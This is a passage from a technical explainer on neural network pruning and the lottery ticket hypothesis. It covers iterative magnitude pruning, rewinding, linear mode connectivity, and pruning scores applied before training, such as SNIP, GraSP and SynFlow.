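| Sparsity | Tokens per second | Speedup | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.47 | | 13,596 |
| 50% | 72.81 | 1.33 | 8,870 |
| 70% | 104.89 | 1.93 | 5,603 |
| 90% | 139.47 | 2.56 | 2,918 |
| 95% | 216.98 | 3.98 | 1,743 |

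At 50% sparsity, memory falls by only 35%, because the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored. The speedups apply to generating text one token at a time, when the GPU multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector and spends much of its time reading weights from memory. They would probably be smaller on a server that handles many requests at once, because it can use each weight it reads for several requests.

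On ordinary processors, unstructured pruning speeds models up at lower levels of sparsity. For a model with 2.7 billion weights, Mozaffari and colleagues quote speedups from the SparseGPT experiments of 1.82 times at 50% sparsity and 2.16 times at 60%. Removing whole rows and columns leaves smaller dense matrices that need no special software, but the speedup can still be small. When Zhu and colleagues removed 15% of the weights in a block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large this way, the block ran only 1.03 times as fast. Removing 30% made it run 1.31 times as fast.

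## The lottery ticket hypothesis and how winning tickets are found

Every pruning method described so far starts from a trained network, so it saves resources only after training. If a network works as well with a tenth of its weights, training just that tenth from the start should take much less computation. Until 2018, researchers generally believed that this did not work.

### The puzzle

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) had shown that alternating magnitude pruning with retraining can remove most of a network's weights. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, shrank from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate on the ImageNet photograph benchmark stayed at 42.8%. VGG-16 shrank from 138 million to 10.3 million, also with no loss of accuracy.

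Han and colleagues advised against giving the surviving connections new random weights before retraining. Citing earlier research, they argued that the features in such networks depend on one another, and that gradient descent cannot find a good solution again once some layers are reinitialized.

In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) deleted whole filters, the groups of weights that each detect one pattern in an image. They then compared retraining the surviving weights with training a network of the same shape from scratch. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10.

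| Network | Weights deleted | Unpruned | Pruned and retrained | Same shape, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 64.0% | 6.75% | 6.60% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-56 | 13.7% | 6.96% | 6.94% | 8.69% |
| ResNet-110 | 32.4% | 6.47% | 6.70% | 7.06% |

Their tentative explanation was that small networks are hard to train. The results fit this poorly, since ResNet-56 lost the fewest weights but had by far the largest gap. Still, training from scratch did worse in all three cases. A small network could evidently represent a good solution, but training seemed to need a larger network to find it.

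### The hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin proposed that a small network can learn from the start if it has the right initial weights. They changed one step of Han and colleagues' procedure. After pruning, they reset each surviving weight to its initial random value, then trained the small network alone.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Frankle and Carbin hypothesize that a randomly initialized dense network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from its original initial weights, matches the dense network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. In the MIT News article *Smarter training of neural networks*, Carbin compared a large network to a big bag of tickets, only a few of which win. Every possible mask is a ticket, so the number of tickets is very large.

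The formal version compares two training runs. The dense network starts from random weights $w_0$. At step $t$ it reaches its lowest validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training, and its test accuracy there is $a$. The subnetwork starts from $m \odot w_0$, and the mask $m$ stays fixed during training. It reaches its own lowest validation loss at step $t'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask satisfies all three conditions:

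$$t' \le t, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll n$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. The condition on size is needed because a mask of all ones meets the conditions on time and accuracy, although "much smaller" has no fixed threshold. The statement doesn't include a way to find the mask or specify whether other initial weights would work as well.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

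To find winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin used iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Initialize the network at random and save the weights $w_0$.
2. Train it for a fixed number of steps.
3. In each layer, delete the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Return the surviving weights to their values in $w_0$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it once more to see whether it is a winning ticket.

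Each round keeps 80% of what the previous round left, so the density after $r$ rounds is $0.8^r$.

| Round | Density | Round | Density | Round | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 6 | 26.2% | 11 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 7 | 21.0% | 12 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 8 | 16.8% | 13 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 9 | 13.4% | 14 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 10 | 10.7% | 15 | 3.5% |

One-shot pruning trains the network once, deletes the smallest weights until it reaches the target density, and resets the remaining weights to their initial values. It can choose a different mask from iterative pruning. Suppose five weights start at 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and training moves them to 0.9, −0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 1.2. One-shot pruning to 60% density deletes the second and fourth. Iterative pruning deletes only the second, resets the other four and trains again. Without the second weight, the others might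 end at 1.0, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, so the third weight is deleted next instead of the fourth. Retraining therefore lets the ranking reflect earlier deletions, much as recomputing the saliencies does in Optimal Brain Surgeon.

In the first version of their paper, from 2018, Frankle and Carbin compared one-shot and iterative pruning on a digit classifier. One-shot pruning found subnetworks with 25% of the weights that converged 38% faster than the full network. Iterative pruning achieved about the same speedup with 9% of the weights. Pruning rates of 10% and 20% per round preserved accuracy down to smaller sizes than rates of 40% or more, and 20% needed fewer rounds than 10%. Resetting the weights after every round worked better than resetting them only at the end.

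The procedure doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Reaching 21% density takes seven complete training runs, and the winning ticket's own run is the eighth. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, calculated that pruning about 90% of the weights takes 11 rounds, or 1,760 passes through the data if each round takes 160, the number needed to train the dense network once. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Embracing empiricism*, Frankle called the method "reasonably impractical for any real applications", because nobody can find the small network without first training the big one. He still considers it the gold standard, and said the more efficient alternatives find worse subnetworks.

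Like any magnitude pruning, the procedure also makes no use of curvature. Frankle and Carbin left other scores to future work.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) have since combined the two ideas in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. They trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, kept the half of one layer's weights that ranked highest on a score in the style of Optimal Brain Surgeon, and reset those weights to their initial values. After retraining, these networks reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for random masks of the same size and 77.1% for the dense network. A curvature-based score can therefore find tickets too, at least in a toy setting at 50% sparsity. The comparison did not include magnitude pruning, so it is still an open question whether a curvature-based score finds better tickets than magnitude does.

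### From XOR to small image classifiers

The 2018 version began with XOR, a problem Hassibi and Stork had used to test Optimal Brain Surgeon. Two hidden neurons are enough to solve it, but training such a small network usually fails. Frankle and Carbin trained 1,000 networks of each size. They then pruned networks with ten hidden neurons down to two by removing whole neurons with small weights, reset the remaining two to their initial values, and retrained them.

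| Hidden neurons | Found the right boundary | Reached zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| Two, initialized at random | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Two, after one-shot pruning | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| Two, after iterative pruning | 91.5% | 79.4% |

We would expect good pairs to exist here. Ten neurons form five separate pairs, and if each has an independent 17.6% chance of reaching zero loss, 62% of the networks will contain at least one that does. Counting all 45 overlapping pairs raises the figure further. Pruning by magnitude usually found a good pair, which is more interesting than the fact that one existed.

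In the main experiment of the 2019 version, Frankle and Carbin trained Lenet, a network with 266,000 weights in three fully connected layers, on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each round of training lasted 50,000 steps. They measured learning speed by the step with the lowest validation loss, where one would normally stop training to avoid overfitting. They pruned the small output layer at half the usual rate, so their densities differ slightly from powers of 0.8.

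Moderate pruning made Lenet learn faster and raised its test accuracy. After seven rounds, with 21.1% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the dense network did. Test accuracy peaked with 13.5% of the weights left, at about 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's. Further pruning reversed both gains, and with 3.6% of the weights left, or about 9,500, speed and accuracy were back to the dense network's levels.

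The effects were larger on CIFAR-10, where Frankle and Carbin used three convolutional networks with two, four and six convolutional layers.

| Network | Largest speedup | Density | Largest accuracy gain | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times | 8.8% | 3.4 points | 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | 3.5 times | 9.2% | 3.5 points | 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times | 15.1% | 3.3 points | 26.4% |

Reduced overfitting probably explains part of the gain in accuracy. The dense networks fit their training images perfectly but were only about 68% to 79% accurate on validation images, which left a lot of room for improvement. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a network about the size of Lenet, in the standard way and reached 92.3% on the same benchmark. Winning tickets are easier to find when the dense network they must match is weak. On the deeper networks VGG-19 and Resnet-18, iterative pruning found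 no winning tickets at the usual learning rate, a failure that later led to rewinding.

### The same mask with new random weights

A sparse network could learn well because its connections suit the task, whatever their initial weights. To test this, Frankle and Carbin kept each winning ticket's mask but drew new initial weights from the original distribution. Each new network had the same connections and training data as the winning ticket and differed only in its initial weights.

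When Lenet was pruned to 21% of its weights, the network with its original initial values reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the reinitialized network and was half a percentage point more accurate. Half a point is a lot on this task, where Han and colleagues' version of the network had an error rate of only 1.64%. As pruning went on, winning tickets at first learned faster, while reinitialized networks learned more and more slowly.

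Several further tests narrowed down what was special about the original values:

- Surviving weights tend to have started out larger than average. But drawing new weights from the survivors' own distribution helped little, so their general size is not the explanation.
- Deleting the smallest weights before any training worked even worse than reinitializing a winning ticket. Initial size is therefore a poor guide to which weights to keep.
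- Adding random noise with half the spread of the initial weights barely affected accuracy. Even with noise three times their spread, the tickets still did better than reinitialized ones, so the exact values matter less than one might expect.

Frankle and Carbin also compared reinitialized tickets, which keep the winning ticket's mask but have new weights, with networks that had random masks. On Lenet the ticket's mask was better, probably because the digits sit in the center of the image and connections to the blank edges are useless. On the convolutional networks they found no significant difference between the two kinds of mask.

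The experiment supports the conclusion that the mask and the original weights work as a pair, but not the stronger conclusion that the weights were lucky in themselves. Pruning chose the mask based on where training had taken those weights, so it is not surprising that the mask suits them better than other weights.

*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so which neuron learns which feature depends on the random initial weights. Suppose that in one network the first neuron learns to detect vertical strokes and the second horizontal ones, while in another network the reverse happens. A mask made for one network then deletes connections that the other needs.

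To test this, they trained a second dense network from new random weights, matched its neurons to those of the first by comparing their outputs, and rearranged the first network's mask accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the rearranged mask gave higher accuracy than the original at every network width they tried, and its advantage grew with sparsity. Much of the reinitialized networks' lower accuracy therefore comes from a mismatch between the mask and the new weights, rather than from the loss of lucky initial values. However, the rearranged mask worked well only with weights taken from shortly after the start of training, and finding the right arrangement required training the second dense network in full.

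The result of the reinitialization control also depends on how well the networks are trained. Ma and colleagues pruned ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate. After 78 passes through the data, the dense network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the reinitialized ticket 80.3%. After 160 passes, they reached 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%. The original weights still had a clear advantage over new ones, but the ticket was now 2.2 points behind the dense network instead of 0.9. With a larger learning rate, which produced the best dense network, the original weights did no better than new ones.

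Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition. A winning ticket must match a well-trained dense network and clearly beat both the same mask with new weights and a small dense network with the same number of weights. None of the methods they tested found a ticket that met all these conditions.

### Three claims under one name

People use "the lottery ticket hypothesis" for at least three claims: that trainable sparse subnetworks exist, that their initial weights matter, and that ordinary training works by finding these subnetworks.

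The experiments on Lenet and the small convolutional networks are good evidence that such subnetworks exist in those networks, but the general claim is much less secure. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), matching subnetworks "are not known to exist in general at random initialization", although researchers have found them after a short period of dense training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) makes a different claim that often goes by a similar name. It describes subnetworks of random weights that match a trained dense network without any weight training, whereas winning tickets must still be trained.

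Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights, restart from new random values and still match the dense network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original values became important after heavier pruning. When they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights, while reinitialized networks of that size were much less accurate. They suggested that a moderately pruned network still has so many spare weights that it can train well from almost any initial values.

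The most ambitious claim is about how dense networks learn. In the 2018 version of the paper, the hypothesis itself was that training succeeds if one of the subnetworks happens to have a good initialization. The 2019 version states the claim separately as the lottery ticket conjecture, which holds that stochastic gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidates. Frankle and Carbin wrote that they "conjecture (but do not empirically show)" this.

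Finding winning tickets doesn't establish the conjecture. A subnetwork that can learn alone isn't necessarily the part that learned in the dense network, where all the other weights were changing too. Its weights may also reach quite different final values when it is trained alone than they did in the dense network.

Two of Frankle and Carbin's observations fit the conjecture but only weakly support it. Weights that end up in a winning ticket move further during dense training than the others do, but magnitude pruning favors weights that have grown, so some difference would appear anyway. Tickets from larger versions of Lenet were also more accurate than tickets with the same number of weights from smaller versions, as one would expect if larger networks contain better tickets. But the larger versions also have more neurons, which allows sparse arrangements that a smaller network cannot contain.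 The tickets fell back to the original network's accuracy at between 9,000 and 15,000 weights, whatever that network's size.

Toy problems make it easier to see what dense training selects. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of waves with 11 different frequencies, and only one frequency remains after training. For a simplified network, they proved that the surviving frequency is the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment. The winner is therefore decided at initialization, but it is a wave spread across all of a neuron's weights. No mask could isolate it, so it is not a sparse subnetwork in Frankle and Carbin's sense.

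In Bebchuk and Shavit's logic networks, each neuron learns a pattern of four signs for each part of the formula, and these patterns can be read directly from the network. Of the places (a neuron paired with a part of the formula) where the dense network ended up with a useful pattern, 59% had started with at most one wrong sign, compared with 39% of all places. Places that started nearly right were therefore more likely to end up with a useful pattern, but many of them didn't, especially in neurons that already carried several patterns. The other 41% of useful patterns developed in places that had started with more than one wrong sign, so selection among lucky starting points explains only part of what these networks learned.

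## Why larger networks need rewinding, and what a ticket preserves

Researchers found the first winning tickets in small networks. When two groups repeated the experiment on larger networks in 2018 and 2019, resetting the surviving weights to their initial values no longer worked. Frankle, Carbin and others then found that resetting them to their values from slightly later in training did work. This method, called rewinding, also changed what researchers could claim under the lottery ticket hypothesis.

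### Failures under standard settings

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues traced the problem to the learning rate. They deleted 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained the remaining weights from either their initial values or new random ones.

| Learning rate | Dense network | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
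| 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| 0.1 (standard) | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |

At the low learning rate, the original weights help and the sparse network almost matches the dense one, but the dense network is 2.4 points worse at that rate than with standard training. At the standard rate, the original weights make no real difference, and both sparse networks fall well short of the dense one.

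Liu and colleagues suggested that a low learning rate keeps the weights close to their initial values, so a mask chosen at the end of training still suits those values. With a higher learning rate, the weights move further and the mask no longer suits their initial values. When Liu and colleagues deleted whole filters instead of single weights, the initial values gave no advantage at either learning rate.

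Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and on a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. At sparsities from 50% to 98%, training a sparse network from its original starting weights never matched pruning the network during training. New random weights did no better, even with twice as many training steps. However, they took each mask from a single training run that included pruning, so poor masks could partly explain these results.

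Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found the same failure with iterative magnitude pruning in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. ResNet-20, cut to 16.8% of its weights and reset to step 0, ended 3.2 points below the dense network. The gap was 2.8 points for VGG-16 and 2.4 points each for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two ImageNet classifiers that they pruned in one shot to save computation. In all four networks, the same mask with new random weights came within 0.3 points of the mask with its original weights, so keeping the original values made almost no difference.

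### Testing whether training has settled

To find out why, Frankle and colleagues measured how much the outcome of training depends on chance. Even from identical starting weights, two training runs differ because each sees the examples in a different random order, with different random crops and flips of the images. The test works as follows:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps and make two copies.
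2. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random order.
3. Mix their final weights in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture.

If $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$ are the final weights and $E$ is the error rate, the instability is the highest error on the straight line between them, minus their average error:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha w^{(1)} + (1-\alpha)\, w^{(2)}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(w^{(1)}) + E(w^{(2)})\big]$$

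Suppose the copies have error rates of 8% and 9%. If the worst mixture has an error rate of 9.5%, the instability is 1 point and both copies lie in the same valley. If the worst mixture has an error rate of 90%, a high ridge separates them. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if its instability was below 2 points. Two networks with no such ridge between them have linear mode connectivity. This also matters for merging, because averaging two networks produces a point on the line between them.

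Only LeNet, the small digit classifier, was stable from the start. For every other network, copies made at step 0 ended up so far apart that the worst mixtures were no better than random guessing, but all of these networks became stable early in training. The table shows when each one did, as a share of the full training run, and gives the same measurement for heavily pruned subnetworks.

| Network | Dense network stable after | Pruned subnetwork stable after | Accuracy lost by resetting to step 0 |
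|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0% | 0% | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20 | 3% | 0.8% | 3.2 points |
| VGG-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | 3.5% | 2.4 points |

In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, later copies agree even when they have as much time to drift apart as earlier ones. Frankle and colleagues gave the copies a full-length training run whatever the value of $k$, and the results did not change.

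The subnetworks that failed at step 0 were exactly the unstable ones. Frankle and Carbin had found tickets in deeper networks by lowering the learning rate or raising it gradually, and these adjustments made the subnetworks both stable and accurate.

### Rewinding

If a subnetwork fails because training has not yet settled, one remedy is to start it from a later point in training. Frankle and colleagues did this by changing one step of iterative magnitude pruning. They saved the dense network's weights at step $k$, and after each round of pruning they reset the surviving weights to those values instead of the initial ones. The subnetwork then trains alone from $m \odot w_k$ instead of $m \odot w_0$.

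In each of the four larger networks, the subnetworks began to match the dense network's accuracy at about the same rewinding point at which they became stable. Subnetworks with random masks of the same size, or with the original masks and new random weights, stayed unstable and less accurate at every rewinding point.

Stability and accuracy are closely linked, but not always. In ResNet-20, they occurred together only with between about 51% and 13% of the weights left. With more than 80% left, even random masks matched the dense network, and below 13% no mask did. The evidence is also only correlational, so some third property of the early network could produce both.

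In the experiments on larger networks, rewinding still yields trainable subnetworks, but only after some dense training, not at initialization. This weakens the original hypothesis. Because these subnetworks no longer start from a lucky random draw, Frankle and colleagues called them "matching" instead of "winning tickets".

The short period of dense training before the rewinding point raises accuracy substantially. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, tracked ResNet-20 through its first 4,000 steps. Accuracy reached 55% after 400 steps and almost 80% after 2,000, and the final accuracy was 91.5%. A subnetwork rewound to step 500 therefore starts with weights from a network that already classifies more than half the images correctly.

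These results show that iterative magnitude pruning does not find winning tickets at initialization in larger networks under standard settings, though such tickets may still exist. Rewinding also does not reduce the computation the search requires. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) still count rewinding among the best methods for finding tickets, but call it computationally prohibitive.

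### Signs, and masks that do some of the training

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) proposed that a subnetwork's trainability depends on the signs of its initial weights rather than their exact values. They took tickets from a digit classifier and three small CIFAR-10 networks and replaced the initial weights in several ways. Tickets with new random values trained poorly, as Frankle and Carbin had found, but tickets with new values and the original signs trained about as well as those with the original weights. Tickets even trained well when all the surviving weights in a layer were set to the same magnitude, each with its original sign.

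This fits Frankle and Carbin's finding that adding moderate noise to a ticket's initial weights does little harm. Noise with half the spread of those weights flips only about 15% of their signs, and fewer among the larger weights that tend to survive. Zhou and colleagues concluded that gradient descent works well even when weights start at the wrong size, but that it doesn't easily move them through zero.

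The explanation does not carry over to deeper networks. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos combined the signs of ResNet-20's weights from one point in training with the magnitudes from another. Signs from step 500 with initial magnitudes did no better than the initial weights, but magnitudes from step 500 with initial signs did substantially better. By step 2,000 the signs helped too, though neither the signs nor the magnitudes alone were as good as both together.

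They also shuffled the step-500 weights within each layer, which keeps the overall distribution but changes which connection has which value. This removed the entire benefit of the first 500 steps, so what the network gains early on is specific to individual connections. Some of that gain does not depend on the labels, because training on an unrelated task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, could roughly replace the early phase. But this training took about 32 times as long, and training on random labels did not help at all.

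Zhou and colleagues' other idea, that applying a mask is itself a form of training, has held up better. Suppose training moves one weight from 0.3 to 0.02 and another from 0.3 to 0.8. Magnitude pruning sets the first to zero, close to its trained value, and resets the second to 0.3. Overall, the masked initial network is closer to the trained network than the unmasked one was.

To test this, they froze the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and accuracy usually fell. They then zeroed only the deleted weights that had shrunk during training and froze the rest at their initial values. This worked as well as ordinary pruning at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Zeroing the same number of deleted weights at random did worse, and zeroing the ones that had grown did worse still. Applying the mask to an untrained digit classifier raised its accuracy from 10%, which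 is chance, to almost 40%. These controls are good evidence, but only for networks with at most six convolutional layers.

### The landscape across pruning rounds

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what information a mask from the end of training provides when a larger network is retrained from a point near the beginning. They used the same straight-line test to compare the trained networks from successive rounds of pruning. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rewinding to step 0 or a very early step produced subnetworks that were less accurate than the dense network, and ridges separated the solutions from successive rounds. When the rewinding point was late enough, the subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy and there were no ridges between successive solutions.

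Their interpretation is geometric. Deleting weights confines the network to a flat slice through the loss landscape where those weights are all zero. A good mask selects a slice that still passes through the low-error region around the previous solution. The mask doesn't specify where in the slice that region lies, so the network has to be trained to reach it again.

A pruned network can reach the same region of the loss landscape as the network before pruning because training from the rewinding point tolerates disturbance. Paul and colleagues tested this by moving the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance that the next round of pruning would move them. Wherever pruning succeeded, the disturbed network also ended up in the same region as the undisturbed one.

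The same picture explains why pruning has to proceed in rounds, and here the Hessian returns. Let $D$ be the number of weights left before a round, $R$ the distance the network moves when some of them become zero, and $\lambda_i$ the curvature along each of the Hessian's $D$ principal directions. If the loss is a parabola near the minimum, the network can move $r_i = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ in direction $i$ before the loss rises by a tolerable amount $\varepsilon$. For randomly oriented slices, the largest fraction $f$ that one can delete in a round is then about

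$$f_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

Each flat direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and each steep one nearly 0. If 30% of the directions are flat, with $r_i = 3R$, and the rest are steep, with $r_i = R/3$, the limit is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 34\%$. Deleting more weights increases $R$, which lowers the limit. The landscape gets steeper as the network gets sparser, so later rounds allow less pruning than early ones.

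The formula accurately predicted when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights before failing, and Paul and colleagues found that this was because the smallest weights tend to lie in flatter directions. Magnitude pruning therefore finds many of the weights that Optimal Brain Damage identifies by computing curvature. Paul and colleagues could not explain why small weights and low curvature go together.

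The purpose of retraining between pruning rounds is to produce a new supply of small weights to prune. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate doesn't produce them, and it fails at high sparsity. Learning-rate rewinding does, even though it keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule. Masks found this way also work when applied at the early rewinding point, so finding a good mask doesn't require rewinding the weights during the search.

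This is the best-supported account for networks of realistic size, but it has gaps. The first round often breaks the pattern, because the dense network is not yet stable and a network with 80% of its weights has many good solutions. On ImageNet, a ridge in the loss separated the earliest matching solution from the last, so a series of small connected steps can still end in a different valley. The account also describes where the good solutions lie but not what the networks there compute.

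### How much depends on the architecture

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for tickets in Bayesian networks. These networks store a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and draw new weight values for each prediction, which helps estimate how uncertain the prediction is. If tickets depended on exact weight values, one might expect not to find them in these networks.

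Kuhn and colleagues pruned ordinary and Bayesian versions of three image classifiers over 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian tickets behaved much like the ordinary ones and mostly kept their accuracy up to about 90% sparsity. This similarity is less surprising because the standard deviations of the Bayesian weights started at only 1% of the usual scale of the initial weights, so the starting values were still nearly fixed.

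Kuhn and colleagues got the more useful result by testing the tickets' masks and weights separately. They either kept the mask and drew new weights, or kept the weights and shuffled the mask. Only some of the shuffles preserved the number of surviving weights in each layer.

In the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG11, the ticket's mask with new weights did nearly as well as the original ticket. So did a shuffled mask, as long as each layer kept the same share of its weights. Shuffles that changed those shares destroyed the advantage. These tickets therefore mostly preserve the share of weights kept in each layer, which is higher in the early layers and lower in the deep ones. The original mask with new weights did slightly better than a shuffled mask, so the exact pattern of connections adds a little.

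The third classifier was a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. Only the original mask with the original weights did well, and every other combination lost accuracy at about the same rate as pruning progressed. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have assumptions about images built into their structure, while a transformer has to learn them, but they did not test this explanation. Vision transformers usually train on far larger datasets first, so the result may apply more to small transformers trained from scratch than to the ones in common use.

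They also moved tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian ones, which took three to six times as long to train. For ResNet and VGG, the transplanted tickets were about as accurate as those found by Bayesian training throughout, so the information in them does not depend on one way of training. Frankle and colleagues mention a similar finding by Morcos and others that rewound subnetworks transfer between image tasks.

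### Preserved features in a toy model

We can learn little about what the surviving weights do from the number kept in each layer or from a slice of the loss landscape. Bebchuk and Shavit could examine this directly in the sign patterns of their small logic networks. They think a ticket preserves a set of these patterns, which they call feature codes, rather than particular weights.

The patterns are visible only when a neuron's weights are combined with the layer before it. Each pattern depends on many weights, so deleting some weights changes all of a neuron's patterns. One example network was 97.8% accurate when dense. Applying the mask to its trained weights reduced accuracy to 72.5%, but applying the same mask to its initial weights gave 85.6% with no further training. Removing the other weights had made many useful patterns appear, which is a concrete mechanism for Zhou and colleagues'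 idea that masking is a form of training.

Bebchuk and Shavit then compared tickets with random masks of the same size. Both left about 37% of the initial patterns within one wrong sign of a useful pattern. But of the patterns that became useful during training, 69% had started that close in the tickets, compared with 55% under random masks. Rewinding to the tenth pass through the data raised the figure for tickets to 79%.

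After retraining, the tickets recovered 53% of the dense network's patterns in the same neurons, compared with 20% for random masks. Recovery was consistently higher when Bebchuk and Shavit counted a pattern wherever it appeared, because training often rebuilt patterns in different neurons. This is their main evidence that which patterns a network has matters more than which neurons hold them.

The evidence that preserving these patterns makes a ticket good is weaker. With rewinding, many more patterns started close to their final form, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Some sparse networks also reached high accuracy with patterns quite unlike the dense network's. In the widest networks, with 128 to 256 neurons in the layer, the method of choosing the mask hardly mattered because every method came close to perfect accuracy.

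Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to curing cancer in mice, and do not claim that the same patterns exist in larger models. Testing the idea in a large network would require a way to identify its features before and after pruning. In the toy model, the researchers knew in advance which features to look for.

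## Finding a subnetwork before training

Iterative magnitude pruning finds a good mask only after training the network many times. The lottery ticket hypothesis led researchers to hope that they could find the mask with little computation before training, and then train only the sparse network. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (Wang, Zhang and Grosse, 2020) cites an experiment in which fixing the sparse pattern in advance made training five times as efficient on suitable hardware.

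### Three scores for an untrained network

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed the first score designed for this purpose. They gave each weight a mask entry $m_k$ and calculated how fast the loss changes as that entry moves slightly below 1. If $g_k$ is the slope of the loss for weight $k$, the rate of change is $w_k g_k$, and the score is its share of the total:

$$s_k = \frac{|w_k\, g_k|}{\sum_j |w_j\, g_j|}$$

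SNIP deletes the weights with the lowest scores in one step, then trains the rest normally. One batch of 128 images was enough to score a CIFAR-10 network. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 has $|w_k g_k| = 0.1$, while a weight of 0.1 with a slope of −3 has 0.3, so SNIP would keep the smaller weight. Because the score is an absolute value, SNIP also keeps weights whose deletion would lower the loss by a large amount. Lee and colleagues reasoned that such a weight matters for the task and that training can still correct its value.

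SNIP uses the same Taylor expansion as Optimal Brain Damage but keeps the slope term, $-g_k w_k$, and drops the curvature term. An untrained network is far from the minimum that Optimal Brain Damage assumes, so its slopes are not zero.

Wang and colleagues objected that an untrained network does no better than guessing, so there is little reason to preserve its loss. They wanted to preserve its ability to learn. A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss in proportion to $g^\top g$, the squared length of the gradient. Moving the weights by $d$ changes the gradient by about $Hd$, and therefore

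$$\Delta(g^\top g) \approx 2\, d^\top H g$$

Deleting weight $k$ means setting $d_k = -w_k$ and leaving the other entries at zero. Without the constant factor, this gives the score for their method, GraSP:

$$s_k = -w_k\,(Hg)_k$$

A positive score means that deleting the weight should strengthen the gradient, so GraSP deletes the weights with the highest scores. It computes the product $Hg$ in a few passes through the network, without writing out the Hessian $H$. Like Optimal Brain Surgeon, GraSP accounts for interactions between weights, but it uses them to predict the gradient instead of the loss, and it does not adjust the surviving weights. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives SNIP's score without the absolute value. Wang and colleagues used GraSP to delete 80% of the weights of an untrained VGG-16, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points.

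SynFlow needs no data. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, designed it to prevent layer collapse, in which pruning deletes an entire layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed, so no signal can pass through the network. They proved that for scores of the form $w_k\, \partial R/\partial w_k$, where $R$ is any function of the network's output, the scores in each layer of a simple ReLU network without biases add up to the same total. A layer with a million weights therefore has an average score one hundredth of that in a layer with 10,000, and pruning in one step empties the largest layer first. SNIP and GraSP scores follow nearly the same pattern. Pruning in rounds prevents the collapse because a layer's average score rises as the layer shrinks.

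For SynFlow, Tanaka and colleagues replaced every weight with its absolute value, set all inputs to 1 and added up the outputs:

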